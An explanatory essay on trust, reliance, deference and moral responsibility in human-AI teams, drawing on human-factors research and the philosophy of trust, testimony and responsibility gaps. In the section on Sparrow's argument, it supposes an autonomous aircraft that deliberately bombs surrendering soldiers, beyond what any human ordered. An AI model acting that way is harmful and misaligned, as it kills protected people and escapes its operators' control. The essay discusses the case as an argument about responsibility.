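# Trust, Dependence and Moral Responsibility When People Work with AI

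## Trust, reliance, deference and responsibility: the basic ideas

A human-machine team is one or more people and an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose combined work produces a decision or an action. Researchers study when people follow the AI system, when they should, how prolonged use affects their own abilities, and who is responsible when the joint work causes harm. Psychologists and engineers have studied some of these questions since the middle of the twentieth century, at first with aircraft and factory control rooms. Work on responsibility draws on a much older philosophical literature about when a person deserves blame.

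An ordinary case involves most of these ideas. A doctor in an emergency department orders a chest scan for a patient who is short of breath. Software analyzes the scan and reports no blood clot. The doctor sends the patient home, and two days later the patient comes back seriously ill, with a clot that was visible on the original scan.

### Trust, reliance and deference

The doctor relied on the software, meaning that she acted on its output. Reliance is a behaviour, so an observer could find it in the hospital's records. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on someone or something despite the risk, and the records may contain little evidence of it. In *Trust in automation*, an influential review, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Other researchers had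 used the word for an intention, or for the act of depending itself. Lee and See separated these using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow.

Whether people rely on a system depends on their circumstances as well as their trust in it. A doctor may trust the software but not use it because opening it takes longer than reading the scan. She may also doubt it but follow it anyway because a dozen patients are waiting and no radiologist is on duty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, also notes that a person can have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether people rely on a system.

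Deference is narrower than reliance. To defer to a machine is to adopt its judgement in place of one's own because the machine made it. If the doctor had studied the scan, seen no clot, and then noticed that the software agreed, she would not have deferred, though the record would look the same. In February 2026 two academics at the Wharton business school coined the phrase "cognitive surrender" for a strong form of deference. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes it as giving up control of the thinking and adopting the AI's judgement. The phrase implies disapproval, but deference is not in itself a fault. Patients defer to doctors every day and are mostly right to.

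Overreliance is accepting machine output that is wrong, as the doctor did. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right, as when the software correctly reports a clot and the doctor dismisses it. Older work, including Lee and See's, uses the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for these. An override is any human decision that differs from the machine's recommendation, so it can correct an error or introduce one.

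An invented example shows why researchers need both measures. Suppose the software answers a yes-or-no question about 100 scans and gets 90 right. A doctor who accepts every answer is right 90 times and overrelies on the software in all ten cases where it is wrong. Her colleague overrides the software on fifteen scans, five where it was wrong and ten where it was right. He halves the overreliance but is right on only 85 scans. Whether his patients are better off depends on which mistakes he caught, since a missed clot usually does more harm than a needless further test. Raees and Papangelis treat reliance as appropriate only when a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Neither doctor does this well, because she accepts everything and he only weakly distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

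### What the machine does in the team

The scan software is an adviser. It gives an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. Other systems write drafts, such as letters, case summaries or computer code, which a person edits and signs. Checking a draft differs from checking a yes-or-no answer because the reader has to notice what the draft leaves out as well as what it gets wrong. An agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching files, changing code or sending messages, while a person checks on it at intervals. It may act many times between checks, and rejecting its work can mean undoing actions it has already taken.

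In each arrangement, an organisation may appoint a human overseer whose job is to check the output and who can reject it or stop the machine. According to the Straits Times column, Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The boundaries between the roles are loose. Lee and See warned that reliance is usually a matter of degree. The same system may also advise at one time and act alone at another.

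The phrase "artificial mind" describes such systems by the work they do, which once took human thought, and does not imply that they are conscious. People react to these systems without first settling that question. Lee and See cite experiments in which people responded to computers much as they respond to other people. Dominant users tended to prefer software that told them what they should "definitely" do, while submissive users tended to prefer software that said "perhaps". People can therefore come to trust a system because of how it speaks, even if that has no connection with its accuracy.

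### Control, knowledge and three kinds of responsibility

The doctor and the software both helped cause the harm to the patient, but causing a harm is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. We would hesitate to blame him for it.

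Philosophers usually say that moral responsibility requires control over the act and knowledge of what one is doing. On one standard account, control means that the person could have done otherwise. On another, which the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed, it means that the process that led to the act was the person's own and would have responded to good reasons for acting differently. On either account, the formal power to reject an AI system's output is not enough to show that a person had control. A doctor who has twenty seconds per scan, and whose manager questions every override, can reject the output but has little opportunity to find a reason to.

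The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with a case in which John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. Philosophers have proposed four things he might need to be aware of to deserve blame: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what the consequences may be, and that he has an alternative. They disagree about whether all four are necessary. The doctor knew that she was discharging a patient but not that the patient had a clot.

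But ignorance does not always excuse. Most philosophers hold that John is still open to blame if he didn't know what the button did because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above it. The same would apply to a doctor who never opened the scan, or who skipped the training session on what the software tends to miss.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that a person is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for an earlier act that produced it, and that she must have met the knowledge condition when she acted. If she is ignorant because she skipped training, for example, she must have known at the time that skipping it was wrong and might leave her ignorant. People often become ignorant without any such act. An overseer whose attention faded over a year of correct outputs may never have decided to stop checking, and Zimmerman's argument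 would excuse her, as it would many other people. His opponents answer that a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy still seems blameworthy, and that on his view people could escape blame by deliberately not thinking. Many of them hold that a person can meet the knowledge condition through knowledge she isn't thinking about at the time. This seems a better account of the doctor, who would have said at once, if asked, that the software makes mistakes. Its implications are less clear for an overseer whose employer told her that the system was practically never wrong.

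"Responsible" can mean different things. A person is blameworthy when she deserves blame, and the two conditions, control and knowledge, apply to this kind of responsibility. She is answerable when others may properly ask her to explain and justify what she did. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. If the doctor read the scan carefully but missed a faint clot, she could be answerable without being blameworthy, because she would still owe the family an explanation. The hospital could be liable although nobody on its staff deserves blame.

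Usage varies, especially for "answerability". Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), uses it for one of three distinct conceptions of moral responsibility, the one that concerns a person's judgements about what was worth doing. Other philosophers use it differently. Here it has the plain sense of owing others one's reasons. This is close to a sense of responsibility that Buddeberg lists in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), along with authorship of an act, with the liability that goes with it, and the duty of care for a task. The duty of care is forward-looking. It determines whose job it was to check the scan, which an inquiry often has to establish first.

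A harm for which someone ought to be responsible, although nobody meets the conditions, is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

### Fitts, Bainbridge, and Lee and See

Engineers came to these problems by asking which jobs to give to machines. Paul Fitts and nine other psychologists compared the strengths of people and machines in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report that Fitts edited for the American Air Navigation Development Board. Their list has eleven entries. People did better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines did better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating,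 and doing many things at once.

Fitts and his colleagues compared people with the machines of 1951 and said they could not foresee what later machines would do. Current AI systems recognise patterns and recall facts well enough to make parts of their list of human strengths look dated. The method of comparing people with machines has lasted better than the list's entries. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend it as a fair description of why tasks go to machines at all, which is that machines do them better. The critics they cite object that giving a task to a computer also changes the person's remaining work, often in ways that nobody planned.

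The 1951 report already contains part of this objection. Fitts and his colleagues advised against having machines run the traffic while people watch for trouble, because people grow bored during long periods of inactivity and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who has not been following the traffic also cannot take over intelligently in an emergency. They proposed the reverse, that "in general machines should monitor humans", and pointed to the railways, where people kept the trains moving and automatic equipment guarded against collisions. The chairman of the committee that submitted the report expected readers to dispute this.

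Three decades later industry had largely gone the other way, and Bainbridge (1983) described the result in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too hard to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. But skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic process may have become a beginner again, and she has to take over when the process is behaving strangely and controlling it takes more skill than usual. She also lacks a picture of its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to build one up.

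The operator's other task is to monitor the automatic system. Bainbridge cited laboratory work in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. A company also installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job properly. If the computer decides faster and on more factors than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

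She was writing about industrial plants and flight decks, in a short paper based on earlier studies, with no new experiment. Her claim about fading skill, now usually called deskilling, is therefore a prediction when applied to doctors or programmers. She also predicted that the first overseers of automated plants, who were former manual operators, would have successors who never got the chance to acquire the manual skills they relied on.

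Lee and See argued that because an operator cannot check everything, her trust should match what the system can do. They called this match calibration. Trust that exceeds the system's capability, or overtrust, tends to produce overreliance, while too little trust leads people to reject help they could use. Lee and See's examples include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for a day before the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

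Besides being calibrated on average, trust needs what Lee and See called resolution, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and specificity, so that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. A doctor whose overall confidence in the scan software is about right will still misjudge it if she trusts it equally on large clots, where it is excellent, and small ones, where it is poor. A suspicious temperament is not much protection either. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See thought that trusting people might be better at adjusting their trust, but said the idea needed more study.

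### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Whether the doctor should have deferred and whether she deserves blame are philosophical questions. Data on how often doctors defer can't answer them, but facts about attention and workload affect what anyone could fairly expect of her.

Controlled experiments can show what makes people follow wrong advice, because the researcher decides who sees which output and knows the right answer. But the conditions differ somewhat from those of real work. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and seven experiments simulated the AI. Such experiments are good evidence that an effect exists, but weaker evidence of its size in a hospital where staff know the software and treat real patients.

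If skill fades, it fades slowly, so a single laboratory session will not detect it. Follow-up studies, which return to the same people after weeks or months, can detect it, but people who come to rely on a machine may have been different from the start. Field studies can show whether machine advice changes decisions and results at work, with real caseloads and consequences. However, employers who introduce the software often change the staffing or the rules in the same month, which makes the software's effect hard to isolate.

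Accident investigations and court cases give the most detail about how a particular team failed and whom the law held liable, and statutes set out what an overseer must do. None of these sources can be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because no one opens a case file for the thousands of scans that doctors and software read correctly.

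## Arguments about when it is right to defer to a machine

Most arguments about deferring to machines adapt older arguments about deferring to people. Philosophers disagree about whether one can trust a machine at all, how a person should use its answer in their own reasoning, and whether it is worse to follow a machine on a moral question than on a factual one.

### Trusting a machine and merely relying on it

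In Lee and See's sense, a doctor trusts her scan software if she is willing to depend on it despite the risk. Many philosophers mean something more by trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier distinguished trusting people, which involves depending on their good will towards us, from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, she wrote, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them, because they were depending on his habits and not on any concern for them. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. If they learn that someone has poisoned food in the local shop, they may still have to buy food there, and may now count on security guards to deter poisoners.

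Philosophers have turned this distinction into a test: a person was trusting, rather than only relying, if a failure could amount to a betrayal and not just a disappointment. Close supervision therefore leaves little room for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust explains that people who monitor and constrain someone may rely on him but do not trust him.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applied the test to AI. He was answering the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had proposed in 2019 that people should trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. His argument has three steps:

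1. To trust someone is to have confidence in him, to believe him competent and to be vulnerable to what he does. It is also to expect him to act from good will, or because he recognises what he owes us, and this is why he can betray us.
2. An AI system feels nothing, so it has no good will. It also cannot bear responsibility for what it does, so it owes us nothing.
3. People can therefore rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

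Some philosophers define trust less strictly, as a reasoned prediction that another party will do what one hopes. AI systems can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan thinks the definition describes only reliance. He borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears the law. They can predict his behaviour, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan also borrows the philosopher Herman Tavani's story of a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur will not run a red light, even though the passenger's wife urgently needs a hospital. The passenger is disappointed, but Tavani conceded that calling this a betrayal would be unfair because the robot's programming left it no alternative.

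It seems safe to say that scan software lacks good will. Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and a chatbot that drafts letters and writes computer code fits that description poorly. But his argument depends on feeling and responsibility, which a system does not gain by doing more kinds of tasks. Even the strict tradition does not permanently rule out trust in machines. The philosopher Karen Jones, whose account of good will Ryan draws on, wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

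Trust may not always involve an expectation of good will. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) points out that people at work often trust a colleague's competence without thinking much about how that colleague feels about them. He also recalls a well-known counterexample, the confidence trickster, who depends on his victim's good will but does not trust the victim.

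Several philosophers have broadened the notion of trust to cover objects. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff 2023) describes C. Thi Nguyen's view that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will do its job. In this sense, a climber can trust a rope, and Kant's neighbours trusted Kant once they stopped checking whether they could rely on him. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) explains why people might also feel betrayed by an object. They feel betrayed when their own hands or memory fail them, and a tool they use without question has become something like a part of them. Philip Nickel, writing about medical AI, thinks we trust a system when we give it discretion over something we value and expect it to serve its purpose, but he blames the designer if it fails. Ferrario treats trust as a matter of degree. When it is appropriate to rely on a system, the less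 someone monitors it, the more they trust it.

Tallant takes an intermediate position in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*. He thinks people really do trust ladders to hold their weight, but Viehoff reads him as adding that they do so by mistakenly treating the ladder as an agent. Ryan similarly thinks that people can trust AI but that their trust is misplaced. He also fears that calling machines trustworthy lets their makers escape responsibility. Viehoff argues that if machines are the wrong kind of thing to trust, they are also the wrong kind of thing to distrust, so people lose a familiar way of objecting to them. This loss seems modest, since people could still call a system unreliable or dangerous.

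Much of this is a choice about how to use the word "trust". *Keep Trusting* sensibly proposes treating trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a common core. Jones expected a trusted person to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. A colleague who knows that the doctor is counting on her may mention, unprompted, that she has never seen a scan like this one. Whichever word we choose, the software has no such motive, though its designers may have built in a warning. So the doctor's case for following it has to rest on evidence of its accuracy. If the company that sold the software hid that it misses small clots, the company has betrayed the doctor, and Ryan's account allows for that.

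### How a machine's answer should enter one's reasoning

A source, such as a thermometer, can be accurate without good will. Suppose the software is better than the doctor at finding clots. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls such a source an "epistemic authority", a term from the theory of knowledge. It means someone who is much better placed than you are to reach the truth in some field, and who you correctly believe can help you reach it.

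He thinks some AI systems qualify. Others might hesitate, because philosophers usually define testimony as something a speaker intends to communicate, and current systems probably have no such intentions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, proposes avoiding this difficulty by reasoning about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they are. Either approach allows the existing arguments about human experts to be applied to AI.

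One argument draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote about authority over actions. Suppose two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who hears both sides and rules. If one of them then weighs her ruling against his own opinion of the case, he has missed the point of arbitration. Under what Raz called pre-emption, the parties should let the ruling replace the reasons behind it, not add it to them. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces her earlier ones. Lange calls the version for machines AI Preemptionism, in which the user lets the output of a recognised artificial authority replace her own reasons for and against the conclusion.

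The main argument for pre-emption is based on track records. Suppose a source is right more often than the doctor. If she also gives her own opinion some weight, she will sometimes depart from the source. Those departures help only if she is right more often than the source in those cases. She cannot pick out the cases where she is more likely to be right, so giving weight to her own opinion will make her less accurate.

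The argument is sound for anyone who cannot pick them out, but defenders of the total-evidence view think that people often can. They hold that an authority's verdict is one reason among others, perhaps a very strong one, and that a person should believe what all her evidence supports.

An invented example shows how the advice differs. Of every 1,000 patients who have the chest scan, 100 have a clot. The software detects 90 of those clots and misses ten. It correctly clears 810 of the 900 patients who have no clot and raises a false alarm for the other 90. Of the 820 patients it clears, ten, or about one in 80, have a clot. The hospital orders a second test whenever the chance of a clot is above one in 50.

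The doctor's patient has a swollen leg, had surgery last week and has had a clot before. The software analyzes only the image. Suppose half of all patients with that history have a clot, and the software is as accurate for them as for everyone else. Out of 1,000 such patients, it will miss 50 clots and correctly clear 450 people, so one in ten of the patients it clears has a clot.

A doctor who lets the software's verdict replace her own reasons relies on its general record, puts the chance of a clot at one in 80, and sends the patient home. A second doctor, who weighs all the evidence, puts the chance at one in ten and orders the second test. They treat him differently even though both think he probably has no clot. If his history were so alarming that 95 out of 100 such patients had clots, the second doctor would conclude that he probably had one, even after the software had cleared him.

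That case seems to strongly support the total-evidence view, but a defender of pre-emption has two good replies. One is that the decision of Raz's arbitrator displaces only the reasons she was supposed to consider. The software had no information about the swollen leg, so its verdict does not displace that reason, and a moderate pre-emptionist would also order the second test. AI Preemptionism, as Lange defines it, has no such limit and is therefore easier to criticize.

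The other reply is that the example assumes the doctor's estimate is correct. Suppose instead that she puts the risk of a clot at one half because she remembers one terrible case from last month, when the true risk for such patients is one in 50. Then only about one in 440 of the patients the software clears has a clot, and the tests she orders for them help almost nobody. People who cannot tell how good their own evidence is may do better by setting it aside. Experiments can test whether people improve results on average when they override machine advice.

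A doctor can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose she looks at the scan herself and feels vaguely uneasy about a shadow the software has already analyzed. Her unease may still add something, since she can notice what the software misses, but it is not independent of the software's analysis in the way the swollen leg is.

Lange sides with the total-evidence view, mainly because he thinks the standard objections to pre-emption are stronger when the authority is a machine. One objection is that an authority may lack a reason that the layperson has. Users who admire a system's record may assume it has already taken account of everything they know. Another is that people may defer to a corrupt authority without being able to see that it is corrupt. Incoherence or obvious bias can reveal this in a human expert, but he thinks machines lack such signs. A third is that a person who gives up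 her own reasons may get none back, because many systems return an answer without an explanation.

These are serious objections to careless deference, but they are weaker against the track-record argument, which concerns sources that have shown they are reliable. An unexplained answer can still be the one most likely to be true. The point about warning signs is also too broad, because chatbots do produce hedges and explanations, although a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

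The rule that he finally recommends is simpler than weighing everything. A user should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has shown its accuracy.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

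Under Lange's rule, the doctor defers to the software except in four situations. The rule works well for the patient with the swollen leg, because the leg is evidence that the software did not take into account. The doctor's unease about the shadow fits none of the four situations, so under the rule she defers, exactly as she would under pre-emption, although a strict total-evidence view would give the unease some small weight. In practice, Lange's rule is pre-emption with exceptions. That may be a point in its favour, since a busy doctor can apply it without arithmetic.

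### Whether the total-evidence view preserves expertise

Lange claims that another advantage of his view is that it encourages experts to keep developing their skill. Experts who always defer may lose the skill they would need to notice a mistake. On his account, experts can always withdraw their deference, so, he argues, they have to stay active enough to spot reasons to do so.

He offers no data for this, and his rule gives little reason to expect it. Without reading a scan, a doctor can find out whether anyone tested the software on children, whether the hospital has logged errors, and whether a second system disagrees. Only the search for evidence that the software did not consider requires her medical knowledge, and it exercises her skill at taking a history more than at reading images. When she finds nothing, she defers, so she will defer more often and get less practice as the software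 improves.

The rule also sets out what a doctor ought to notice, but it doesn't make her able to notice it. The operators Bainbridge described had a duty to step in when something went wrong, but that duty didn't maintain their skills. Doctors have to get their expertise some other way. For example, a hospital could have them read a share of scans before they see the software's answer, but that would be an addition to the rule and would take time. Follow-up studies are needed to measure how quickly skill fades without such practice.

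Lange accepts that his standard is demanding. He thinks few current AI systems easily qualify as authorities, but that narrow medical imaging tools can come close when they have undergone rigorous clinical testing and clinicians can question odd results.

### Whether moral deference is worse

Now suppose the doctor has one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. An AI adviser recommends giving it to the younger one. If she accepts the recommendation without understanding why it is right, she is deferring to the adviser on a moral question. Many people who see nothing wrong with accepting a laboratory's blood result would be uncomfortable with this.

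Alison Hills gave an influential explanation of the discomfort in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She distinguished knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. Someone who understands can explain the reason in her own words, draw the conclusion from it herself, and apply it to a somewhat different case. A person can get moral knowledge from a reliable adviser but has to form the understanding herself. Hills thought that we have strong reason to seek this understanding and that taking someone's word is a poor way to get it.

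Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, draw on her later work to explain what a person lacks without it. Someone who knows only that they should not steal from a friend will not know what to do when the next case involving theft is slightly different, and will be unable to justify themselves to others. The doctor owes the older patient's family an explanation, and "the software recommended it" hardly explains the decision. Virtue ethicists add that good character takes practice and involves doing right for the right reasons. The philosopher Fileva makes the more social objection that moral thinking is partly a collective effort, and that people who always defer are free-riding on the work of others.

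But understanding is valuable in factual matters too. Landes and colleagues themselves give the example of a student who memorises many events in the fall of Constantinople and still does not see why the city fell. So moral and factual deference seem to differ in degree, and the difference probably reflects how much moral understanding we expect of any ordinary adult. The value of understanding also does not show that it is wrong to accept a verdict when one has to act immediately, since the doctor can follow good advice and work out the reasons later.

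Paulina Sliwa defended moral deference in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012). People often ask a friend what they ought to do, and we usually think well of them for it, particularly when they suspect that self-interest is distorting their judgement. Sliwa argued that when moral deference looks bad, the explanation is something other than the deference itself. For example, the person may be ignorant of something that any decent adult knows, or may have no good reason to regard the adviser as an expert.

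David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that deferring can reduce the risk of wronging others. If an adviser is more likely than the doctor to be right, and the doctor's mistake would wrong someone else, her insistence on her own judgement exposes that person to a greater risk for the sake of her own moral achievement. The patient may lose the bed, which matters more than the doctor's moral education. When an error would harm other people, it is hard to see how Hills's point about understanding could outweigh the added risk.

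Enoch's argument is hard to apply to a machine because it is hard to establish that the machine is more likely to be right. When the scan software misses a clot, the patient comes back ill, but no comparable event shows that the older patient should have had the bed. The doctor could compare the adviser's past verdicts with her own judgement after calm reflection, or with the judgement of colleagues she respects, but this measures agreement rather than accuracy, and it helps least in the cases where she is most in doubt. Some questions that look moral are also partly factual. Software may have a track record of predicting which patient will survive, but none of judging whether survival chances should decide who gets the bed. If the adviser's recommendation combines the two, she may trust the moral verdict more than she should because the predictions have been reliable.

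### Advisers that ask questions, and epistemic heed

Landes and colleagues conclude that an artificial moral adviser should prompt its user to think instead of giving her orders. They start with an example in which Rahij can either tell Sonja that it is raining, so that she takes his word for it, or point at the window and let her see for herself. Similarly, an "authority machine" tells the user to order the vegan pizza, while an "inspiration machine" asks her why she might choose it over the steak.

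Some philosophers have imagined systems that would make our moral decisions for us. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a milder version, in which the user enters her own values and the system recommends actions that fit them and warns her about biases. Landes and colleagues object that she never has to question the values she entered. They prefer the Socratic adviser that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers developed, which mainly asks the user questions.

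They reason that an adviser improves someone morally only if it improves her motives. Following its orders leaves her motives as they were, so if someone switches the system off, she is no better than before. Working out the reasons for herself, however, can change her motives.

Understanding what is right can lead a person to do it, but it may not. A person may understand perfectly well why she should give to charity and still spend the money on herself. The same philosophers describe this weakness. They also concede that a question such as "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as an order, and that much depends on whether the user treats the output as something to think about. They judge an adviser by whether it improves the user, whereas Enoch was concerned with the person who suffers if the user gets it wrong. A Socratic adviser suits someone who has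 time to reflect on how to live, but it suits the doctor with one bed less well unless its questions are quick and good. Experiments can test what people actually do with a machine's moral advice.

In *AI and Phronesis* (2022), Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry that people who leave decisions to machines will get less of the practice through which they acquire phronesis, Aristotle's word for the practical wisdom to judge particular cases well. A personnel manager who leaves hiring to an algorithm, for example, gets less of this practice even if the algorithm hires more fairly than she did. By contrast, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes the principle that people should defer whenever feasible to a machine far more intelligent than they are, because it would probably be right more often than they are on most topics.

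The principle of epistemic heed is meant to satisfy both. Under this principle, a person uses her own judgement as far as she can. She also studies the machine's output and reasoning, compares them with her own, and leans towards the machine where it is clearly better. Because she works through the problem herself, she gets the practice she would miss under Lange's rule.

Following the principle takes more time than deferring to the machine. Its defenders compare someone who follows it to a person who walks when she could drive, because walking is good for her health. The comparison works when the delay affects only the walker, but a doctor who works through a problem for the sake of her own wisdom while a patient waits is using the patient's time as well as her own. The principle also assumes that the person can follow the machine's reasons, and it was originally stated for a perfect superintelligence,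 which no present system is.

### When a person cannot check the machine

If a nurse on night duty cannot read scans, her opinion of one deserves almost no weight. Pre-emption and the total-evidence view therefore both imply that she should go by the software's answer if it has a good record with similar scans. She may still know something the software had no access to, such as that the patient's breathing has got much worse since the scan. She should act on that, most simply by calling a doctor.

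She can also ask, without any skill in radiology, who tested the software, on what sort of patients, and what kinds of mistake they found. If nobody can tell her, the track-record argument does not apply, and a confident answer from the software gives her no reason to defer. She should then look for another source or, failing that, choose the course that does least damage if the software is wrong, which here probably means keeping the patient under observation. If she does get answers about the software's record, she is trusting the people who supplied them, and in Baier's full sense, since they could betray her by hiding failures.

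A machine's moral verdicts call for more caution, because nobody can show the user a comparable record of accuracy. She can use the machine to find facts and considerations she had missed, and adopt its verdict if she can state a reason for it that she would be willing to give to the person it affects. If she can't, and a mistake would harm someone else, Enoch's argument favours asking a person whose judgement has proved better than hers and who can explain it.

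Her employer may still appoint her as the human overseer of the scan software. Deferring to it may then be the best she can do, and she does nothing wrong by it. But her approval adds no evidence that the software's answer is right, and a patient who hears that a member of staff has reviewed his scan will think he is safer than he is.

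## Arguments about who is responsible when a human-machine team does harm

An overseer who cannot judge a machine's output may still have to sign off on it. A bank loan officer, for example, might approve 200 of a machine's recommendations a day, which gives her about two minutes for each. The software shows her the applicant's income and debts, a risk score, and a recommendation to lend or refuse. Its developer trained it on the bank's past loans, and it keeps adjusting as borrowers repay or default.

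After a year, an audit finds that the software has been turning down six people a day who could have repaid, and that the officer approved every refusal. Four of the six belong to an ethnic minority that makes up only 20 of the 200 daily applicants. The files do not record ethnicity, but the software had come to treat certain postcodes and spending habits that are more common in the minority as signs of risk. The developer's tests before the sale had shown no such pattern.

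The bank has discriminated against four people a day, and philosophers disagree about whether someone must be to blame for this kind of harm.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that sometimes nobody is. He had worked as a programmer before he turned to philosophy, and his argument depends on how learning software works. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what she did.
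2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The operating manual tells the user what the machine will do, so a user who follows it is responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the fault.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, in response to surroundings that nobody can fully foresee. Neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do in each case.
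4. Often nobody can supervise it effectively either, because it has information that people lack or works too fast for them.
5. For some of the harm that such machines do, therefore, nobody has enough knowledge and control to be responsible.
6. Society cannot do without these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. It has to find some way of dealing with the gap.

A candle illustrates the second step. Everyone knows what candles do, so someone who burns their house down while using one is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles should not explode.

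For the third step, Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that learn where people are waiting. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should wait there, and they should stop doing so when it ends. They learn this by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable, and one day they may leave an executive stranded for half an hour while he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have foreseen that particular wait. An engineer also cannot read what the program has learned, because a neural network stores it as numerical weights, not as a list of rules.

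Matthias considered having a human expert check every answer, but objected that if there were an expert for every machine, nobody would need the machine. His example was software that looks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. The bank, by contrast, employs a human checker but gives her too little time to check. When supervision fails there, it is partly because of a decision by the managers, so the failure is a poor reason to excuse them.

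The argument is weakest where it infers lack of knowledge from unpredictable behaviour. In a footnote, Matthias grants that people can predict learning machines statistically, for example by saying that 97 per cent of lifts perform close to their best. He dismisses this because a statistic does not rule out errors. But people often deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing whom it will hurt, as a drunk driver does. If the bank knows that lending software can discriminate, it knows enough to have a duty to check whether its own does.

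Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, although the bank could be liable to the people it refused even if nobody there deserved blame.

### Sparrow's version for weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagined an unmanned aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be committing a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should stand trial when the aircraft does it.

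Sparrow first ruled out the programmers. They may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and an aircraft that learns from experience will make choices they could not predict or control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He also ruled out the commanding officer. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but Sparrow thought this comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it does. Holding the aircraft itself responsible would make sense only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thought that punishment requires suffering that would move us as human suffering does.

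Sparrow's argument has a moral premise that Matthias's lacks. He argues that we owe it to enemy soldiers and their families that someone be responsible for the deaths we cause, so it is wrong to fight with a weapon that typically makes this impossible. Matthias thought society could not give up learning machines, whereas Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects Sparrow's treatment of the commander, arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility for what such weapons do. Sparrow's argument also depends on machines being more than tools but less than persons. He compared them to child soldiers, who make enough decisions of their own to escape their commanders' control but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves. Loan software is hard to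 see this way, because it calculates scores for a purpose the bank chose, and the bank can switch it off.

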